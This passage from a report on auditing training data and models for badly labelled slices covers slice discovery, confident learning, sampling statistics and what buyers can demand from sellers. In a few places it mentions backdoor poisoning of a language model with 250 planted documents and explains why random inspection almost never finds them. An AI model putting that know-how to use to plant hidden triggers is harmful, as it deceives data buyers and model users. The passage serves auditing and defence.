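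### How often the search succeeds

Eyuboglu and colleagues ran 1,235 tests on photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a known bad slice. Their method, Domino, found the slice in 36% of the tests, and earlier methods found it in at most 23%. On photographs, the phrase Domino ranked first was the correct name for 35% of rare slices, 41% of slices with a misleading cue and 39% of slices with wrong labels. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no bad slices.

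Sorting cases by label and prediction, so that all the missed positives go in one group and all the false alarms in another, is much simpler than Domino's clustering and did better on misleading cues in photographs. An auditor can do this in minutes before trying anything more complicated.

Newer methods have higher recovery rates but require more from the auditor. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that first predicts concepts people have named, such as a bird's size or a person's hair colour, and bases its answer only on those. It then groups the network's mistakes by the concepts involved. The table compares three methods on the same type of network. The "top ten" columns show how many of the ten most typical cases in the best-matching cluster belonged to the known bad slice, and the "whole cluster" columns show the share of all cases in that cluster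 that did.

| Test data | K-means, top ten | Domino, top ten | CB-SLICE, top ten | Domino, whole cluster | CB-SLICE, whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 9% | 62% | 83% | 24% | 76% |
| CelebA (faces) | 12% | 64% | 84% | 53% | 66% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 15% | 86% | 91% | 40% | 86% |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 8% | 41% | 100% | 2% | 95% |

The top ten cases in a Domino cluster were usually a much better match than the rest, so an auditor who looks only at the first few could badly misjudge what the cluster contains.

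CB-SLICE also found a fault nobody had planted, in which the network misread a 3 on the right as a 2. But somebody has to choose and label the concepts first (the bird data has 112 for body parts alone), so the method has some of the same weaknesses as listing slices in advance. The tests also covered only two kinds of known slice, rare groups and groups with a misleading cue. *GH-ESD* (2025) similarly criticizes the field's benchmarks for mostly testing simple misleading correlations in whole images.

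Slices with wrong training labels seem to be harder to find. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, trained chest X-ray classifiers with one of three planted faults and used a version of Domino to search for the affected slice. They compared its top ten cases with a baseline that skipped clustering and took all the model's mistakes.

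| Cases with the planted attribute | Misleading cue | Rare slice | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mistakes, no clustering | 47% | 30% | 67% |
| Clustering on images | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| Clustering on reports and metadata | 55% | 85% | 74% |
| Clustering on metadata alone | 54% | 91% | 36% |

For wrong labels, clustering on images was no better than taking all the mistakes, and only three of the seven combinations of images, reports and metadata beat that baseline. Metadata did very well on the rare slice because the planted attribute was the angle of the X-ray, which the metadata records.

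An auditor should expect worse results than these, because the search returned up to five clusters per test and Liu and colleagues reported the one that best matched the planted slice. An auditor wouldn't know the slice, so they couldn't choose a cluster that way. Each test set had only 300 cases, with 20% from the bad slice. Raising that share to 30% improved the results for wrong labels, so some of the difficulty came from having too few cases.

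On real data, nobody has a list of the true bad slices to compare with. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues tested whether slice discovery could help hospitals monitor a model in use (*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, MICCAI 2025). They left the labels out of Domino's clustering so that a hospital could group new patients before anyone knew their correct labels. They defined 15 groups on one set of images and measured accuracy on another, which had about 22,000 images in the chest X-ray test and 68,000 in the skin test.

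For X-rays, the search found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were at about 90%. Splitting the same patients by recorded details such as sex, age and other conditions revealed no group that low. For skin lesions, one group of 738 had an accuracy of 5%.

The 5% figure is a real warning about false alarms, but the group behind it may not correspond to any particular kind of lesion. Only 17 of the 738 lesions were malignant, so the model must have called nearly all of the benign ones malignant. The clustering gave a lot of weight to the model's predictions, so the group may consist largely of lesions that the model called malignant. Because malignant lesions are rare in this dataset, most of those calls would be wrong even if the model did equally well on every kind of lesion. Using a separate test set doesn't settle whether the group is a particular kind of lesion, because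 the algorithm also sorted the new cases by prediction.

### Groups that look bad by chance

An auditor who searches through many groups will find some that look bad even if the model has no weak spots. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on every kind of case, and an auditor divides 10,000 test cases into 200 clusters of 50 without looking at the errors. Each cluster has about a 2.5% chance of ten or more errors (80% accuracy or less), so about five of the 200 will look that bad by luck. If the auditor then tests those five on 50 new cases each, there is about a 12% chance that any of them does as badly again.

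The auditor could instead set a stricter limit and skip the new cases. To keep the chance of any false alarm among the 200 clusters below 5%, the limit would have to be 15 errors out of 50. But the auditor would then miss about 94% of slices with a true accuracy of 80%. The 5% bound also doesn't hold for algorithms such as Domino, which use the errors to form the clusters and so produce bad-looking clusters more often than chance would.

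An auditor can also check the real groups against random groups of the same size. In an experiment on CIFAR-100 photographs, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found subclasses with accuracy more than 30 points below that of their class. When they shuffled the subclass names within each class, the variance in accuracy between subclasses fell by 66% on average, so chance could explain only about a third of the original variance.

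People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a real pattern. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs and asked them to describe where an object-recognition model did badly. The researchers then gathered new photographs matching each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points lower than on the object in general.

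About 73% of descriptions based on Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% for another algorithm, PlaneSpot, and 35% for randomly chosen mistakes. Only Domino's advantage over randomly chosen mistakes was statistically significant. When three students saw the same group from an algorithm, they all gave the same description only a quarter of the time.

Descriptions that fitted the photographs well were no more likely to be correct. Those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the algorithms' groups. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithms search for mistakes. For example, an algorithm might group 20 photographs of trains at night that the model missed, even though the model recognises most trains at night.

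To confirm a slice, an auditor therefore has to describe it without referring to the model's answers, collect new cases that fit the description whether or not the model got them right, and label them correctly. For the skin lesions, the auditor would have to find out what the 738 look like and test the model on other lesions that look the same.

### Finding wrong labels from a model's predictions

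Slice discovery is used to look for cases where the model's predictions differ from the labels, usually on the assumption that the labels are right. Confident learning uses the same differences to look for wrong labels. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) developed the method in *Confident Learning*, and the software that flagged suspicious labels in ImageNet is based on it.

The auditor first splits the data into several parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, because a model can memorise wrong labels it has trained on. In one test on CIFAR-10 photographs in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, 8–58% of the labels were wrong, but a fully trained model's predictions differed from less than 2% of its training labels.

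Next, the auditor sets each class's threshold to the average probability the model gives that class across the examples labeled with it. If an example's probability for a class other than its label reaches that class's threshold, its label is suspect. If an example reaches more than one threshold, the class with the highest probability counts. The table shows six made-up X-rays.

| X-ray | Label | Probability of fracture | Probability of normal | Result |
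|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fracture | 0.90 | 0.10 | Label accepted |
| 2 | Fracture | 0.80 | 0.20 | Label accepted |
| 3 | Fracture | 0.10 | 0.90 | Probably normal |
| 4 | Normal | 0.05 | 0.95 | Label accepted |
| 5 | Normal | 0.15 | 0.85 | Label accepted |
| 6 | Normal | 0.40 | 0.60 | Not counted |

The threshold for "fracture" is 0.60, the average of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.10. The threshold for "normal" is 0.80, the average of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60. X-ray 3 is suspect because its probability of being normal, 0.90, is above the 0.80 threshold. X-ray 6 reaches neither threshold, so it is left out of the count.

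The auditor then enters the counts in a grid, with given labels as rows and likely true labels as columns, and scales each row to match the number of examples given that label. Here one of the three fracture labels appears wrong and none of the three normal labels do, so the estimated error rate is one in six.

Confident learning can be accurate when errors are scattered. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* reports 11 tests on photographs whose labels contained random errors or mistakes by ordinary annotators and websites. The method's estimate of the error rate averaged 93% of the true rate, and about 85% of the labels it flagged were wrong.

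### When the model has learned the error

The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that this is often false, because some examples in a class are easier to mislabel than others. A bad slice breaks the assumption by definition, since a fracture from the bad hospital is more likely to be mislabeled than a fracture from anywhere else.

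In dataset B, the bad source has 2,000 wrong labels and 500 right ones. If the model can recognise the source and the wrong labels follow a consistent pattern, splitting the data at random doesn't help. Every part contains records from that source, so when the model predicts labels for one part, it has already learned the pattern from the others. Its predictions match the 2,000 wrong labels and disagree with the 500 right ones.

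If the predictions are confident enough to reach the thresholds, the method flags the 500 correct labels and none of the wrong ones. An auditor who accepted its corrections would make every label in the source wrong. If the model's confidence stays near 80%, which is how often the wrong answer appears in that source, it probably won't reach the thresholds and the method will flag nothing. The true error rate is 2%, but the method would estimate 0.5% in the first case and 0% in the second.

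Larson and Leach observed something similar in the RVL-CDIP documents. Their reviewers judged 11.8% of the test labels to be wrong or doubtful, but confident learning with 11 different models gave estimated error rates of only 2.0% to 6.0%. The flagged pages included only 11–23% of the bad labels, and roughly half of the flags were mistaken. LayoutLMv3, the most accurate model, gave the lowest estimate and found the fewest bad labels.

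| Category | Bad labels, according to reviewers | Pages flagged | Bad labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 30.7% | 5.6% | 12.3% |
| Budgets | 21.3% | 5.2% | 14.9% |
| Forms | 16.5% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
| Emails | 11.1% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| Presentations | 6.3% | 9.0% | 40.2% |
| Résumés | 1.5% | 1.6% | 32.0% |

The flags also don't reliably show where the problem is. The method flagged a larger share of presentations than of letters, although letters had almost five times the rate of bad labels. Of the letters that reviewers moved to another category, 84% were memos, so a model trained on the original labels learns to call that sort of memo a letter.

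*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), which looks at data extracted from scientific papers, argues that no purely statistical method can tell a repeated error from the truth once most of the values contain that error. In that case, the auditor needs outside knowledge, such as the laws of physics or a record of where each value came from.

If the sources are recorded, the auditor could improve the test by leaving out one source at a time instead of splitting dataset B at random. The auditor would train a model on the other 39 sources and compare its predictions with the labels of the source left out. A model trained on the clean sources should disagree with about 80% of the bad source's labels. A high rate of disagreement could also mean that the source's cases are unusual or difficult, so someone still has to look at them. The test fails if several sources share the same mistake.

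### Having people relabel the data

The reliable method is to have people who didn't produce the original labels check them against a written standard. The document dataset RVL-CDIP had never had one, so Larson and Leach wrote criteria for all 16 categories. Seven student volunteers then spent about two years recording whether each of the 400,000 documents fitted its category. The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure" answer and a sample of the "yes" answers.

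Most buyers could not do this for a whole dataset, but a sample can give a close estimate of the error rate. In earlier work, Larson and colleagues checked 1,000 training documents from each category, or 4% of the full collection. They estimated that 9.8% had wrong or ambiguous labels, and the full review of the training data found 10.5%. The full review also found patterns that the sample had missed, such as press releases that appeared under both news articles and presentations.

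The students could see each document's assigned category, which may have made them more willing to accept it. A buyer can avoid this by hiding the original labels. The new annotators also shouldn't reuse the seller's instructions without checking them.

### With the data and without it

A buyer who can only query a finished model can still list slices, read errors and run slice discovery if they have their own correctly labeled test cases. These methods can show that the model fails on some group, but not whether the cause is wrong labels, too few examples or a misleading cue.

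A buyer who has the dataset can look for wrong labels directly, even before anyone has trained a model on it. The buyer can run confident learning with their own model, leave out one source at a time, and relabel a sample. These checks don't show whether a particular finished model has learned the errors, so a buyer who has both the dataset and the model should also test the model.

An auditor who has the finished model and its training data can also use the method in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*. It checks which of the model's parameters each example would change if training continued, and flags the example if that pattern fits another label better. It took 14 seconds for 5,000 images, compared with about 23 minutes for confident learning, which had to train four more models.

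In the same 11 tests, 94% of its flags were correct, but its estimate averaged only 74% of the true error rate. It mostly missed labels that are easy to confuse. On one set of photographs, it found 54% of errors between unrelated classes and 28% of errors between similar ones. The tests did not include errors concentrated in one recognisable source, so it is unclear whether the method would find a slice like the one in dataset B.

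A seller can run this method without handing over the data. For a task with ten classes, the seller sends the auditor 24 numbers per example and a few totals for each class, and the auditor calculates the flags from those. The researchers could not reconstruct recognisable images from these numbers. The buyer still has to trust that the seller calculated the numbers honestly and included every record.

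## How many records must a buyer inspect?

A buyer who knows where each record came from can find a badly mislabelled source by inspecting a few hundred records. Without that information, inspecting the same number gives a fair estimate of the average error rate but little else. Random inspection has almost no chance of finding a few hundred planted documents in the text used to train a large language model.

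### The chance of missing a slice

If a slice makes up a share p of a dataset, each record drawn at random has a chance of 1 − p of coming from somewhere else. The chance that a random sample of n records misses the slice completely is therefore

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of drawing at least one member, this has to be 0.05 or less, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Slice's share of the data | Records needed for a 95% chance of drawing at least one member |
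|---|---|
| 2.5% | 119 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.00016% | About 1.9 million |

The size of the dataset hardly matters. Finding a member of a 0.5% slice requires inspecting about 598 records, whether the dataset has 100,000 records or 100 million.

The last row is the share of planted text in the training data of the largest model in the backdoor experiment described earlier, where 250 planted documents were enough to create the fault. If those documents were of average length, an inspector spending one minute per document would need more than 15 years of full-time work to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A sample of 10,000 documents would have a 1.6% chance of containing one.

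The buyer also needs to draw several records from the bad group and notice what they have in common, because a single wrong label among 598 records looks like an ordinary mistake.

### Ten records from each source

Datasets A and B each have 40 equal sources and 2% wrong labels, but all of B's errors are in one source, which is 80% wrong. Suppose a buyer draws 400 records from B at random and accepts the dataset if no more than 3% of them, or 12 records, have the wrong label. The expected number of errors is 400 × 0.02 = 8. Writing C(400, k) for the number of ways to choose k records from 400, the chance of 12 errors or fewer is

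Σ C(400, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98⁴⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.94, adding up the terms from k = 0 to k = 12

B therefore passes about 94% of the time. So does A, because the sum depends only on the average.

The buyer could instead take a stratified sample, which has a set number of records from each known slice. Ten records from each of the 40 sources also makes 400, so the checking costs the same. Suppose the buyer investigates any source with three or more errors in its ten records. B's bad source escapes only if it has zero, one or two errors, and the chance of that is

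0.2¹⁰ + 10 × 0.8 × 0.2⁹ + 45 × 0.8² × 0.2⁸ ≈ 0.00008

The rule misses the bad source less than once in 10,000 audits. In A, where every source is 2% wrong, the chance that a particular source has three or more errors is

1 − (0.98¹⁰ + 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹ + 45 × 0.02² × 0.98⁸) ≈ 0.00086

If errors are spread evenly across the dataset, each of the 40 sources has a 0.086% chance of triggering the rule. The chance that at least one does, raising a false alarm, is 1 − (1 − 0.00086)⁴⁰, or about 3.4%.

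Most of the gain comes from knowing each record's source, not from sampling equal numbers from each source. An ordinary random sample of 400 records from B would include about ten from the bad source, and at least three of those would be wrong in about 99% of audits. But without a record of the source, the buyer couldn't see that those errors came from the same source. Equal numbers matter more when some sources are small, because a source with 0.5% of the data would contribute only about two records to a random sample of 400. If the sources differ in size, the buyer has to weight each one's error rate by its share of the data to calculate the overall error rate.

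The rule also fails if the bad slice is spread across the sources. If B's errors all concerned one type of patient, and every source had the same proportion of those patients, each source would be 2% wrong and B would look just like A. The buyer should also check whether the eight or so errors have anything else in common.

A source that is 80% wrong is easy to detect, but ten records are too few to find milder problems reliably. A second sample helps. For example, the buyer could inspect 50 more records from any source with at least two errors in the first ten, then investigate the source if five or more of those 50 are wrong.

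| Error rate in the bad source | Found by three errors in ten | Found with a second sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 15% |
| 20% | 32% | 61% |
| 30% | 62% | 85% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 80% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The second sample also cuts false alarms in A from 3.4% of audits to about 0.2%, and it adds only 32 records to the average audit because few sources need it. But this plan still misses most sources in which 10% of the records are wrong, so a buyer who wants to catch those needs a larger first sample.

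### Testing whether quality is uneven

A chi-square test asks whether the error rates of all the sources, taken together, differ by more than chance would produce. The US standards agency gives a worked example in NIST's *Do all the processes have the same proportion of defectives?*, using 300 electronic components from each of five production lots. The numbers of faulty components were 36, 46, 42, 63 and 38, an average of 45. The test compares these counts, and the matching counts of good components, with what equal lots would give:

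χ² = the sum of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

The result is 12.13. Five lots of equal quality would give a result above 9.49 only 5% of the time, so the lots probably do differ in quality. The fourth lot, with 63 faulty components, contributes most of the total, although the test itself doesn't identify which lot is bad.

The usual chi-square tables are inaccurate when the counts are small. Iowa State University's *Categorical Data Multivariate* recommends at least five data points in each category, but ten records from a source with a 2% error rate contain 0.2 errors on average. An exact test, which doesn't use the tables, keeps the total number of errors fixed and calculates how often random placement would spread them at least as unevenly as the buyer observed. Software can estimate that frequency by shuffling the source names among the records thousands of times.

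The probability from chi-square tables can differ greatly from the exact one. Suppose the 400 records contain eight errors, three in one source and the other five in five different sources. The chi-square value is 63.3, and the tables put the chance of a result that extreme at less than 1%, but the exact figure is about 2.8%. The tables are adequate for B, where the eight errors would typically all be in one source, because random placement would do that only about once in eight trillion audits.

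If the buyer tested all 40 sources separately at the usual 5% level, about two would fail by chance. Bonferroni's correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.125% per source. If 2% of a source's records are wrong, a sample of ten will contain two or more errors 1.6% of the time and three or more 0.086% of the time, so the cut-off is three errors. The cut-off rises with the normal error rate, and would be six errors in ten if the data were typically 10% wrong.

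Bonferroni's correction is strict and can miss bad sources when there are several. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the sources it flags. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, used it to test simulated clinical models on 16 diseases and many patient groups.

### When a sample contains no errors

In dataset B, 39 of the 40 samples of ten will have no errors. A buyer who finds no errors in n records can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. People who monitor drug safety use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as one age group.

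For ten clean records, the rule gives a limit of 30% (the exact figure is 26%), so they are weak evidence that a source is good. To show that less than 5% of a source's records are wrong, the buyer needs 59 clean records from that source, or 2,360 across all 40 sources. A limit of 1% requires 299 per source, or 11,960 in total.

The last figure, 299, is slightly too high because the formula assumes that the sample is a tiny part of the source, and 299 records are 12% of a source. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends an exact calculation when a sample includes more than about a tenth of the records. Here, that calculation lowers the number to about 280.

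Each of these limits has a 5% chance of being wrong. A buyer who wants 95% confidence in all 40 limits at once should replace the 3 with 6.7, which more than doubles the number of records.

Dataset developers rarely do this much checking. According to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), only 18% of publications on datasets with human labels gave an error rate. The median sample used to estimate those rates was 200 records, and the median rate was 6%. If 12 of 200 sampled records are wrong, the whole dataset's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 10%. If the sample were split evenly among 40 sources, there would be only five records from each.

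### How factories and health services do it

Manufacturers have long used a version of this check called acceptance sampling. In the simplest plan described in NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, an inspector draws n items from a lot and rejects the lot if more than c are faulty. The pooled check of 400 records is such a plan, with n = 400 and c = 12. The inspector chooses n and c to limit both the producer's risk of having an acceptable lot rejected and the customer's risk of accepting a bad one.

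The international standard for these plans is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). It applies to a series of lots from one producer using one process, so buyers with several producers or processes have to apply it to each separately. The US Department of Agriculture's *Lot Single Sampling Plan* (2011) has a similar rule for processed fruit and vegetables, under which inspectors may not accept or reject part of a lot, such as one pallet, unless they sample that part as its own lot. By that logic, buyers can't accept any single source in dataset B based on a pooled check.

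The ISO standard covers records as well as goods. Under it, inspection becomes stricter if a supplier's faults increase and lighter if quality stays high. That could suit a buyer who receives new data every month, but it is little help with a single purchase.

Klie and colleagues tested acceptance sampling on batches of labels and found that it could need up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate with comparable guarantees. It needs fewer because the buyer only has to decide whether a batch is good enough. Their double plans reduce the number of checks in the same way as the second sample above, because the buyer inspects more records only when the first result is unclear.

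Health services have used a closely related method, lot quality assurance sampling, since the 1980s to find areas with poor services. *Improving data quality and supervision of antiretroviral therapy sites in Malawi* (Hedt-Gauthier, Tenthani and colleagues, 2012) applied this method to patient records, so the study is a useful comparison for a buyer. It covered 19 HIV clinics where supervisors were comparing every patient's treatment card with the clinic's register. Overall, only 1.2% of the records had errors in the patient's outcome, such as whether the patient was still on treatment.

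The researchers also drew 76 records at random from each clinic and failed any clinic with seven or more mismatches. Three clinics had fewer than 76 patients, so the researchers used all of their records. They chose these numbers so that a clinic with 95% agreement would fail at most 10% of the time, and one with 85% agreement would pass at most 5% of the time. All 16 clinics with at least 95% agreement passed. The only clinic below 85% failed, as did one of the two in between. Reviewing only the failed clinics in full would have cut the supervisors' checking time from 28.5 hours to about 8.

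However, correcting the failed clinics barely improved the combined figures. The registers undercounted patients who dropped out of treatment by 5.6% before the corrections and 5.8% afterwards. The corrections didn't reduce the undercount because most of the missed cases were in clinics that passed. A rule that failed any clinic with three or more mismatches reduced it to 2.8%, but took about 13 hours. Sampling by site finds concentrated errors well, but a buyer who also wants to remove scattered ones has to check far more records.

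### Testing a model on small groups

The same arithmetic limits what a buyer can learn by testing a finished model on each group of patients. Often, only a small fraction of a group's patients count toward the result. A cancer detection rate, for example, depends only on the patients who have cancer.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google model in place of one of the two people who read each mammogram. The study started with 50,000 women screened in London, of whom 45,602 remained after exclusions. Of these, 723 received a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. The researchers split the women into 29 subgroups by characteristics such as age, ethnicity and the maker of the X-ray machine, and 25 of the subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers.

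The Siemens subgroup included 2,347 women, but only 35 had cancer. Screening with AI detected two fewer of these cancers than the two human readers did, a difference of 5.7 percentage points. The 95% interval ran from 14.3 points fewer to no difference. Only 0.9% of the model's training images came from Siemens machines, so a real weakness is plausible, but a difference of two cancers is too small to establish it.

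Overall, each arrangement detected about half of the cancers, since many were not found until years after the screening. For a detection rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 17 points with 35 cancers and 6 points with 300, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 385. At the cancer rate in this study, the buyer would need records from nearly 26,000 women screened on Siemens machines to get that many cancers. Comparing two arrangements on the same women is more precise, but the margin for the Siemens comparison was still about 7 points.

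Warren and colleagues reported no notable differences across the subgroups, but they called those results exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons. They also recommended test sets with extra cases from small groups, which is the same remedy as taking ten records from every source.

An audit may find no significant differences because the model treats the groups equally, but Roy and colleagues point out that this can also happen when the audit examines the wrong features or a group is too small. In simulations from *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a statistical test confirmed a planted gap of 0.15 in about 95% of runs when the subgroup had 120 members, and in about 9% when it had five.

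Some groups are too small for any result to be convincing. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates where that limit lies. For example, if a model rejects half of all applicants, it would reject all four members of a group by chance 1 time in 16, or about 6%. Even this worst possible outcome for the group would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) also found in simulations that the common Wald confidence interval is too narrow for very small subgroups, which makes results look more certain than they are.

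For groups like these, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests examining how the system makes its decisions and which features it uses. A buyer could also inspect the training data, as the Siemens example shows. The 0.9% figure is more informative than the detection rate for 35 cancers.

### When the count itself is wrong

These calculations all assume that the checkers recognise every wrong label they inspect. If they catch only 30% of the errors in B's bad source, 24% of its labels will seem wrong, and the three-in-ten rule will find the source in 44% of audits instead of nearly all. If the checkers make the same mistake as the original annotators, they will catch none of the errors, and checking more records won't help.

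In 58% of the outcome errors at Malawi's clinics, the treatment card and the register were both wrong, often because a patient had stopped coming and nobody had updated either one. The supervisors found these errors, but a check that only compared the two documents would probably have missed most of them.

Checkers can also reject correct labels. If they do so 5% of the time, about 7% of the labels from every source in dataset A will seem wrong, and the three-in-ten rule will raise a false alarm in about two thirds of audits. A buyer can measure both kinds of mistake by secretly mixing in records whose right answers are known, including some with deliberately wrong labels. These records need to include difficult cases, since checkers who do well on easy ones may still make the same mistakes on hard ones.

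A sample chosen by the seller can be just as misleading. If the seller of dataset B left out the bad source, a sample of 400 records would contain no errors, and the rule of three would put the error rate below 0.75% when it is really 2%. Even an honest seller can cause this by drawing the sample from the newest files or from records that have already passed a review. Samples picked by software that flags suspicious labels have the opposite bias and make the error rate look too high. Klie and colleagues consider such software useful for finding errors but not for estimating how common they are.

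The buyer should choose the records to inspect, using random numbers and a complete list that gives each record's source. Before the buyer chooses, the seller should hand over the whole dataset, or at least a digital fingerprint of the files, which would no longer match if anyone changed a label. Otherwise the seller could correct the selected records and leave the rest unchanged.

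## What can a buyer ask of a seller, and what do current rules require?

How much a buyer can learn about uneven quality depends largely on the access a seller gives. A buyer needs a list of every record to choose a random sample, but some sellers offer only a description of the data or a finished model to try out. Current laws do little to widen this access, because they mostly require sellers to describe their data and don't give buyers a right to an error rate for each slice of the data.

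### Five levels of access

| What the buyer can use | Best check for uneven quality | Bad slices that can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Compare error rates by source, labeller, date and case type | Any slice the seller didn't measure, or combined with a better one |
| The finished model | Test it group by group on the buyer's own correctly labelled cases | Groups missing from the buyer's test, and faults that need an unknown trigger |
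| A sample the buyer chooses | Relabel records from every source | Small slices, and slices that cut across the recorded sources |
| Queries that the seller or an auditor runs on all the data | Compare counts across every source | Mistakes that all the sources share |
| All the data, with retraining | Remove or relabel a suspect slice and see whether the model changes | Slices nobody suspects, and faults nobody tests for |

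The levels of access can't be ranked in a simple order, because someone who holds all the training data but can't run the finished model may miss a failure that a buyer with only the model would find in an afternoon.

### What to request in writing

Documents are the easiest thing for a seller to provide, so a buyer can ask for them before signing anything. The most useful one is a table of label error rates by source, labeller, date and type of case. It should give the number of records checked in each group, because a 30% error rate could mean three errors in ten records or 300 in 1,000.

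The buyer should ask for the error rate of the worst slice as well as the mean, and should define the slices before the seller calculates anything. Otherwise the seller can lower the worst figure by using broad slices. In dataset B, the bad source is 80% wrong. Combining it with three clean sources gives a slice that is 20% wrong, and combining it with nine gives one that is 8% wrong.

The buyer should also ask who or what produced the labels, what instructions the labellers followed, and whether they saw the original material. In the chest X-ray collections, a label taken from a report could differ from what a radiologist saw in the image. The seller should also say who labelled the validation and test data, since a test with the same errors as the training data can hide those errors.

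Finally, the buyer should ask how many records the seller filtered out of each source and case type, and by what rule. If a filter rejected 60% of one hospital's scans and 5% of the other hospitals', the remaining scans from that hospital may not be typical of its patients.

Some sellers won't have this information. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that developers often treat records of how they made their data as optional and too time-consuming to keep, and that inaccurate labelling is a particular problem in data from outside vendors. A seller that didn't record who labelled what can't calculate an error rate for each labeller, so the buyer has good reason to insist on a sample.

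### Trying the model and sampling the data

A buyer who can use the finished model should ask for its exact version, the cut-off it uses, and permission to run enough cases to test each important group separately. The buyer can then score the model on the groups it has listed and use slice discovery to look for others. For a language model, it also helps to know the subjects and formats of the fine-tuning data, because some faults appear only when a prompt resembles the bad examples.

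Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that a meaningful audit requires at least black-box access, meaning that the auditor can choose the model's inputs and see its outputs but not its internals. They compare this to crash-testing a car. A black-box audit tests the actual product, reveals few trade secrets and still works after the developer changes the model's design.

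Testing a model can reveal a fault, but it doesn't show which training data caused it, so the buyer may not know what to ask the seller to fix. The seller could also deliver a different version from the one it provided for testing, so the buyer should repeat some of the tests after delivery.

To choose a sample, the buyer needs an index that lists each record's source, labeller, date and label, but not necessarily the record itself. The buyer picks record numbers from the index, and the seller supplies only those records, with everything a person would need to relabel them. Sampling ten records from each of dataset B's 40 sources would expose only 0.4% of the data and would almost certainly reveal the bad source.

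The seller could leave a bad source out of the index, so the buyer should compare the number of lines with the size of the dataset used for training and, if possible, have an auditor confirm that number.

### Running checks where the data is stored

A seller that won't hand over its data may still agree to run a buyer's program on it. Suppose the buyer of dataset B, which has yes-or-no labels, sends a program that compares each source's labels with the predictions of a model trained on the other 39 sources, as described earlier. The program returns only 40 lines, each giving a source's code, number of records and number of disagreements.

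If the model is right about 95% of the time on every source, its predictions will differ from about 125 of the 2,500 labels from each clean source and about 1,925 labels from the bad one. The buyer can then tell which source to investigate without seeing any records.

Much simpler counts can also help. If one clinic labels 2% of its scans positive and similar clinics label 10% positive, its labellers may be missing cases. For text, the buyer could ask how many documents on a subject came from each website, or how many contain a suspicious phrase.

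In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a related kind of query that tells the user whether a particular document is in the training data. They warn that a search for exact wording can miss paraphrases and translations. Such a search would also be little use against a planted backdoor unless the buyer already had some idea what the planted documents contained.

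Even counts can reveal private information. Suppose one query shows that 12 of a clinic's patients have a disease, and another shows that 11 of its patients born before 2005 have it. If only one patient was born later, anyone who knows who that is learns the diagnosis. The seller can prevent this by withholding small counts or adding a small random number to each count. Changing a count by up to five would hardly affect the 1,925 disagreements in the bad source, but it could hide a slice with only six errors.

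The buyer also has to trust that the seller ran the program on all the data, so it is better if an independent auditor runs it.

### Why the data alone can't predict behaviour

A buyer with the full dataset can train one model on all of it and another without a suspect slice, then compare them. For example, removing every preference pair that included an answer from any of four source models reduced harmful answers from OLMo 2 by 84%. Outsiders could run this experiment because the model's developer had published the data.

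The buyer would also need a commercial seller's starting model, code and settings to repeat its training. Cen and Alur say the training procedure is arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product, so few sellers are likely to share it. A buyer purchasing data for its own model doesn't have this problem, because it can do a trial run with the procedure it plans to use.

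Without such a run, even a complete audit of the data can't establish how a model will behave. The same records can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on the type of model, its settings and the training objective. If a developer cropped out the stamp that identifies the bad source in dataset B, the model would probably learn the right answers from the other sources, while a model trained with the stamp left in might learn the wrong ones. An audit of the original data would give the same result for both models.

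Cen and Alur give an example from Facebook, which around 2017 made emoji reactions count five times as much as likes when ranking posts. The change unintentionally promoted emotional content, and Facebook's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Checking the posts for errors could not have revealed how Facebook weighted the reactions.

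Shen and colleagues point out that a model may treat groups fairly even if its dataset doesn't represent them well, because developers can give extra weight to groups with few examples. Buyers of a finished model should therefore put their own tests first and use the data to explain the results. They should look more closely at the data where those tests are weak, as with very small groups.

### Do standard documents cover quality by slice?

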